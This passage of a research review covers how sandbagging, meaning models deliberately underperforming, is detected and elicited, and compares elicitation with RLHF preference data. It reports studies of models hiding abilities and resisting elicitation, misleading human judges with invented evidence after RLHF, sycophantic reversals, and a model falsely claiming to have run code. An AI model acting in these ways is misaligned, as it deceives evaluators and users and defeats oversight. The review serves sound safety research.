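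Poor demonstrations worked less well. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself, as in weak-to-strong generalization, but often stayed far below their performance with the password, no matter how many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this shortfall weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to elicit dangerous capabilities.

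When evaluators can grade answers but not write good ones, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the team had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and explaining errors. It worked less well on mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When the lock made the model output random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

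Withholding that arises naturally may be harder to undo than a password lock, which is a simple rule added by fine-tuning. A real model might withhold an ability for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do the tasks well when the password was present, which may have made the hidden skill unusually salient. In a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of training did eventually unlock, which is mildly reassuring, but they needed two to four times as much data as those locked by fine-tuning.

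### A blinded test by the UK AI Security Institute

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but an outside evaluator has to work this out. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic set up to study this problem. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to perform like an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unless a password was present. Cedar did this on most tests, and Oak only on a hacking test. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits such as switching languages. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, and another 80 in which it could train them.

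In the first phase, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly and wrote that they were confident only Cedar should be deployed. Prompting misled them most. They tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, but benign models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes in response to irrelevant text such as Bible verses. They also suspected a benign model that was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked larger, they expected more of it and mistook a real lack of ability for sandbagging.

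Linear probes for deception did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests, and the researchers found after the game that its scores were lower when the password was present. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and they did not work on Oak. The blue team had no good way to check the probes and gave them little weight.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from a Claude model was the most effective method. It raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with the password, and the blue team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test. When the researchers tried it after the game, it raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. A gain from training is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was withholding. Benign models sometimes improved too, by 10 points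 in two cases. The blue team finished with two of its five verdicts correct.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They advise developers to train models on demonstrations of the task being tested, which corrects for a poor prompt as well as for deliberate underperformance. The evidence comes from one blue team and a handful of models, which is too little to establish how often the advice would work.

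### Conflicting results for the same techniques

Prompting failed against Cedar but has worked on other models. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed four models to underperform and measured their accuracy on MMLU, in per cent, after several kinds of elicitation. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply, and noise means adding small random numbers to all its weights:

| Model | No elicitation | Prefilling | Five examples | Noise | Fine-tuned adapter |
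|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 33.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 40.7 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning worked best on three of the four models, but five examples in the prompt beat it on Qwen3. On a password-locked Mistral base model, prefilling and five examples in the prompt each reached about 57%, while a fine-tuned adapter reached 39% and full fine-tuning 28%. A shortage of data may explain the poor fine-tuning results, because Niyigaba and colleagues used few demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who tried only one of these techniques could have missed most of what a model could do.

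Results also depend on how well researchers trained the model to withhold its abilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that success on a model that is trivial to unlock reflects the model's weakness rather than the method's strength. For example, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported consistent gains on sandbagging models, but in the later auditing game, the best noise level multiplied accuracy by only 1.09 on average for sandbagging models, compared with 1.04 for models that were not sandbagging.

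Editing activations can work as well as fine-tuning if the evaluator knows what the model's activations look like when it answers honestly. Hofstätter and colleagues had found that steering vectors failed to unlock hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead set the activation's position along a direction to a chosen value:

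h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v

Here h is the activation and v is a direction of length 1 that separates honest from sandbagging runs. The formula replaces the activation's current position along v with t, the average position in honest runs. In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 in sandbagging runs and 68 in honest runs, and accuracy jumped at roughly 31, about 61% of the way between them. Setting the position to zero therefore fell short of the jump and recovered only about a third of the hidden performance on average, while setting it to the honest value recovered 98%.

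Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, about the same as fine-tuning. A direction found on school science questions also unlocked knowledge about hazardous biology. But a direction taken from models told to underperform recovered about 0% of the gap in models trained to underperform. The honest runs usually relied on the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Without it, the method recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous knowledge.

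*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports that editing a single layer was enough in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. This also relied on known honest runs, and it failed at every layer on a more robust type of lock. The two papers share their authors and much of their method, so neither independently confirms the other.

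Some evidence comes from models that nobody locked, but it concerns tendencies rather than withheld abilities. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier team had found this behaviour only through a large search over prompts. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's parameters on examples of it, and the model reached 64% of the level it showed after training the whole adapter. The figure was 0% for two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Light training may therefore expose a tendency that ordinary prompts miss, but the study did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

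### Whether to test base models as well

Safety researchers disagree about whether developers should also run dangerous-capability tests on the base model. Those in favour argue that preference training can stop a model from showing an ability without removing it. Suppose trainers reward a chess program for giving them a close game and penalise it whenever it wins. The program might become a stronger player while always losing, so its results would not show how well it can play.

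Critics of base-model testing reply that most of the abilities that cause concern, such as writing software and acting as an agent, are ones developers want models to have, so post-training improves them. Base models tend to do badly on long, open-ended tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the base version of GPT-4 performed poorly as an agent. Where post-training teaches a model to refuse, as with biological weapons, a little fine-tuning should remove the refusals. On this view, developers should test a "helpful-only" model, trained to do its best on every request without safety restrictions. Some supporters of base-model testing accept that such a model would probably score higher, but worry about creating it at all.

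The reply is convincing for agents, and a base model can't show abilities gained in later training. But base models have recalled facts better than their tuned versions, and in some comparisons they solved more problems when allowed hundreds of attempts, so testing them could be a useful extra check for hazardous knowledge. Removing refusals also doesn't stop sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to comply with harmful requests, refusals almost disappeared, but the models did not recover their hidden performance.

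### Elicitation without the model's cooperation

Unsupervised elicitation takes its labels from the model's own judgements, so it is especially vulnerable when the model misreports them. Wrong answers that follow a consistent rule could mislead the method, as political leaning did. Probes depend less on what the model writes, and some recovered the truth from "quirky" models trained to give wrong answers. However, the auditing game shows how hard it can be to know when to trust probes.

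The methods that worked best against locked models all used outside information, such as a correct demonstration, a way to grade answers or a record of honest behaviour. Evaluators may have none of these for tasks beyond human ability, and the results with Llama 7B suggest that demonstrations from a weaker source may not be enough. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models trained to underperform can also resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, though monitoring and adding noise to the weights could detect the models tested.

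Training on easier tasks may not help either if a model withholds its ability only on hard ones. In a similar case, demonstrations from other tests barely raised Oak's score on the hacking test, because Oak was not withholding anything on those other tests.

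## Elicitation and human preference data compared as alignment methods

Preference comparisons do two jobs at once. They bring out abilities that a model already has, and they settle which of its possible behaviours developers want. Elicitation can take over much of the first job, but every method needs something to fix its target, meaning something that determines which answers or labels count as good:

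| Method | Human input needed | What fixes the target | Weights change? | Extra cost per use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions, a few examples | The prompt, as the model reads it | No | A longer prompt | An ability stays hidden, or a user's text overrides the prompt |
| Sampling | None for voting or sharpening, a checker or scorer for selection | The model's probabilities, or the scorer | No | Often many times the tokens | A common error wins, or an answer the scorer overrates |
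| Probing | Labels, or a few known answers | The labels, or the most salient contrast | No | Almost none | The probe tracks another feature |
| Self-labelling | A task description, consistency rules | The labels the model finds most coherent | Yes | None | The model learns a more salient concept than the intended one |
| Preference training | Thousands of comparisons | The judges' choices | Yes | None | The model learns to persuade or please the judges |

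Self-labelling and preference training change the model's weights, so a developer trains the model once and the behaviour carries over to every later conversation. Prompting and sampling require extra computation each time they are used.

### What annotators' judgements are for

Whether a model's labels can replace people's depends on why developers asked people for labels. Coyne (2026) describes three possible reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive. Or they may have authority, so developers have a reason to follow their decision because of who made it, even if the developers disagree.

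How designers should recruit annotators and treat their labels depends on the annotators' role. Designers who want an extension of their own judgement should hire people who agree with them, and can overrule any label they dislike. Designers who want evidence about medicine should hire people who know medicine. A group with authority has to be a random or representative sample of the public, and removing members for disagreeing would defeat its purpose.

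InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes a 2022 project at Anthropic as evidence, because its researchers mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Gordon and colleagues' jury learning is closer to authority, because it lets developers choose which groups of people determine a classifier's verdict, and in what proportions.

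Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority over anyone, and that a group has it only if its members represent the population and the developers agree to be bound by their answers. By that standard, much preference data comes from people without this authority. For example, OpenAI's 40 or so contractors had no democratic legitimacy, so OpenAI would have lost none by replacing their labels with a model's own.

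Many instructions leave the annotators' role unclear. An annotator judging whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could apply company policy, their own standards or those of their community. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree. The same ambiguity arises when a model labels pairs using a similar description, but a method such as ICM tends to produce labels that follow one reading throughout. The labels are then more consistent, but developers lose the disagreement that might have alerted them to a vague instruction.

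### Judging facts

Elicitation is most likely to replace human judgements where they serve as evidence about facts, since a model may know more than the people judging it. Training a model on their approval can also make their judgements less reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people check work a model produced before and after RLHF.

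For question answering, 35 judges each saw a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and an argument for one of them by a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether code by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Correct judgements earned higher pay.

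The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was trained on the judgements of people who evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team rewarded a solution if it passed the two simplest unit tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

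| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, judges choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code, which passed the judges' tests but still contained errors.

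The models were small and the judges had little time, so the figures may not apply to expert review of current systems. The programming experiment also used a crude automatic reward instead of human labels, though that reward correlated with human verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (r = 0.63). But the first reward model was trained on judgements made without time pressure, and training against it still made wrong answers more convincing.

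A probe could check answers without relying on people, but the probing method that Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried did no better than chance on the errors that remained after RLHF. The same method had detected deliberately planted coding flaws in another model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. Elicited labels might still give a better reward than hurried judges, but reinforcement learning could then exploit the model's mistakes about what is true.

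Preference data can also reward sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.

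To find out whether preference data encourages this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped an answer win.

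When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They got more truthful answers by prompting the same reward model with a dialogue in which the user asks for the truth. The reward model could evidently recognise truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested, and a prompt was enough to elicit that ability.

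Preference data is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tracked five model families through 13 checkpoints. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. The checkpoints cover supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so imitating demonstrations may be enough to produce this habit. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, so removing human comparisons would not necessarily remove both. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) say that such research does not measure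 how people perceive the answers, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour users would regard as flattery.

### Predicting what people prefer

Annotators' judgements can also be evidence of people's opinions. Base models predict people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions do, so a base model's predictions might replace a survey. However, a single label per question doesn't show how opinion is divided. If 70% of a community finds a lyric offensive, Coyne would have developers give the reward model that percentage. ICM would label the lyric either offensive or not, and sharpening with α = 4 would turn a 70% chance of "offensive" into 97%.

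Preference training narrows a model's output in its own way. Post-trained models tend to return to a few familiar answers, which researchers call mode collapse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to typicality bias, a systematic preference among annotators for familiar text. The ideal solution for KL-penalised training shows how even a mild bias can grow. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality q plus a bonus γ·log p, where p is the probability the base model gives the answer. The solution becomes

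π*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp((q + γ·log p(y|x))/β) = p(y|x)^(1+γ/β) · exp(q/β)

This is a power distribution weighted by quality. With γ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3. If three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, training changes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Without the bonus, equally good jokes would keep their original proportions, so in this idealised case the loss of variety comes entirely from the annotators' taste.

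Mode collapse also hampers later training. *PRISM* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has little new to reward once a model's samples are all variants of one solution.

A prompt can recover some of the variety. In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025, the model lists several answers with a probability for each, and software draws one from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that this works about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% when asked for all the answers and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. With either prompt, the models could still produce many answers that a single reply would not show.

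### Moral judgements without human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, using four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One test consisted of 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. For every model, ICM's labels matched the benchmark at least 81% of the time, more often than chat models did with or without examples. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

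Results on ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios, varied by type of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday morality and from about 58% to 80% on duties and fairness. On utilitarian questions, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But their own example requires little such weighing, since the question is whether playing with a younger brother was more pleasant if he giggled or if he got tired enough to nap without whining. People may simply disagree about such comparisons.

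A model that matches these labels can predict what certain people said. ETHICS used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, set thresholds for agreement (such as four out of five) and discarded ambiguous cases. The Norm Bank likewise records its participants' views and is not presented as a standard. In Coyne's terms, the labels are evidence about a community's opinions. The filtering in ETHICS also removed many of the disputed cases, where it matters most who decides. Mistral 7B's 96% on everyday morality is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a question such as assisted dying.

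To measure social bias, Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. This gave 8,094 claims, such as "women have the right to equal pay". They counted an error when a model failed to affirm a group's rights. The error rate averaged 12.0% for base models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM.

Some of these errors may not be bias. The combinations include the claim that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. A model that labels it false may be describing how North Korea treats its citizens. All the models made far fewer errors when the claims were reworded to say what rights people should have, which suggests that they had taken some of the original claims as descriptions of what happens in practice. ICM also labels each claim in light of the others, which favours a simple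 rule such as "everyone has every right", whereas the base and chat models judged the claims without any examples.

In a further experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used 4,000 ICM labels to train a reward model, which then labelled the rest of about 199,000 Norm Bank examples. The final reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the resulting model won 71.7% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. That margin is surprisingly wide for two reward models of similar accuracy, so it may partly reflect how the judge compared the answers. The version they published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference does not include this experiment in its results.

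### Choices that developers make

When annotators extend the designers' judgement, the designers decide what counts as right. Pretraining text contains both cheerful and formal answers, but it doesn't determine which style a company should choose. Coyne leaves such matters of style mainly to developers because the product is theirs.

A model could still do the annotators' work, which would save labour. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that project managers or clients often choose which values annotators apply. Replacing the annotators with a model would leave that choice with the same people.

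Preference training turns such choices into lasting habits. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from Amazon, gives some idea of what preference training adds after other kinds of post-training. The team fine-tuned a 106-billion-parameter base model on about 9 million examples, then trained it in six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. RLHF came last. Earlier training had made the answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had included an explicit check of final answers for harmful content.

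The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate against an early version of GPT-4 from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard open-ended prompts, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. On these measures, RLHF mostly changed how the model answers open-ended requests and had little effect on its other abilities. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the open-ended answers. The published benchmarks do not include a test of harmlessness.

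Chang and colleagues collected no new human labels. They scored the answers with a public reward model and took the prompts from a public preference dataset, without training on its labels. Because the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons from earlier projects still determined what the model was trained toward. The team ran this stage last because its reward was the easiest to exploit. They also had to choose the prompts carefully, because with prompts from another dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

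Refusals are another choice that developers want to last. Prompted refusals disappear with the prompt, while trained ones stay unless someone fine-tunes them away.

### Decisions that need authority

Elicitation cannot replace asking people when what matters is that the judgement is theirs. Coyne's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The model may know the winner, but whether it should answer is a separate question, on which Coyne recommends seeking democratic input.

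Even if a base model could predict perfectly how a representative group would vote on this question, a developer who relied on the prediction would not have consulted anyone. The prediction would be excellent evidence of what the group would decide, just as a good poll is evidence of how an election will turn out. But a poll can't put anyone in office. Voters can hear new arguments and change their minds, and an election result binds people because the vote took place.

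Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which developers appear to hand decisions to annotators while keeping control themselves. Developers could make a similar excuse with elicited labels by attributing an assistant's political position to the model's own values, even though they chose the model, the task description and the method that produced the labels.

### Written principles with elicited labels

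The proposal from Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM, keeps people involved in setting the target. They suggest combining ICM with written principles as follows:

1. People write a principle, for example that the assistant should correct users' factual mistakes politely.
2. The base model uses ICM to label which of two answers follows the principle better, for many pairs of answers.
3. Developers train a reward model on these labels.
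4. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant against the reward model.
5. People check whether the model has interpreted the principle as they intended.

The design builds on Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, in which a language model, rather than human annotators, applies written principles to answers. It is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Coyne reports that in initial studies, methods of this kind did about as well as or better than RLHF on benchmarks, at a much lower cost. ICM would add its search for mutually predictable labels.

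Combining written principles with elicitation separates two roles that preference data mixes together. The people who write the principles choose the goal, and the model's judgments provide evidence about which answers meet it. The designers write the principles in ordinary Constitutional AI, while Collective Constitutional AI gives that job to an outside group chosen to be representative, which can then set the goal without comparing thousands of answers. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a model to extract principles from comparisons people have already made.

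The model would still make some choices. Principles can conflict, as when a helpful answer about drug doses could endanger someone at risk of suicide. If the written text does not rank them, the labels will follow whatever weighting the model learned in pretraining. Even a clear description may not be enough, since models asked about factual accuracy have followed political leaning instead.

Much therefore depends on the human check. If the model misapplies a principle in 5% of pairs, a random sample of 60 labels has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. But people have to notice it, and after RLHF with the first reward model in the table above, judges rejected only about 35% of the question-answering model's wrong answers. Checkers with the same detection rate would need about 170 labels for a 95% chance of noticing a mistake. If they always overlook a certain kind of mistake,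 a larger sample won't help them catch it. Wen and colleagues suggest scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is hard to check unaided.

The Claude assistant trained without human preference labels is only a partial test of this design. Its constitution was a single sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest, and the experiment did not test whether people could catch a misinterpretation.

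### Knowing a value and acting on it

A model that can label every answer correctly may still not act on what it knows. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems and confirmed that each assistant could name the right poet when asked. They then attributed each poem to someone else and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name without correcting the user. Eliciting the poet's name showed that an assistant knew who wrote the poem, but not that it would correct a user who got it wrong.

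The moral benchmarks have the same limitation. In one ETHICS scenario, the model has to judge whether feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog was clearly wrong. A model that answers correctly might still break such a norm during a long task if breaking it would help.

In the combined design, reinforcement learning can fail to turn labels into the right behaviour even when every label is correct, because the labels cover a limited set of answers and the reward model has to generalise to the rest. Developers therefore need to test the trained assistant's behaviour as well as the labels, especially where following a principle conflicts with pleasing the user or finishing the task. These tests also have limits, because a model that can withhold an ability during an evaluation might also behave differently when it recognises a test.
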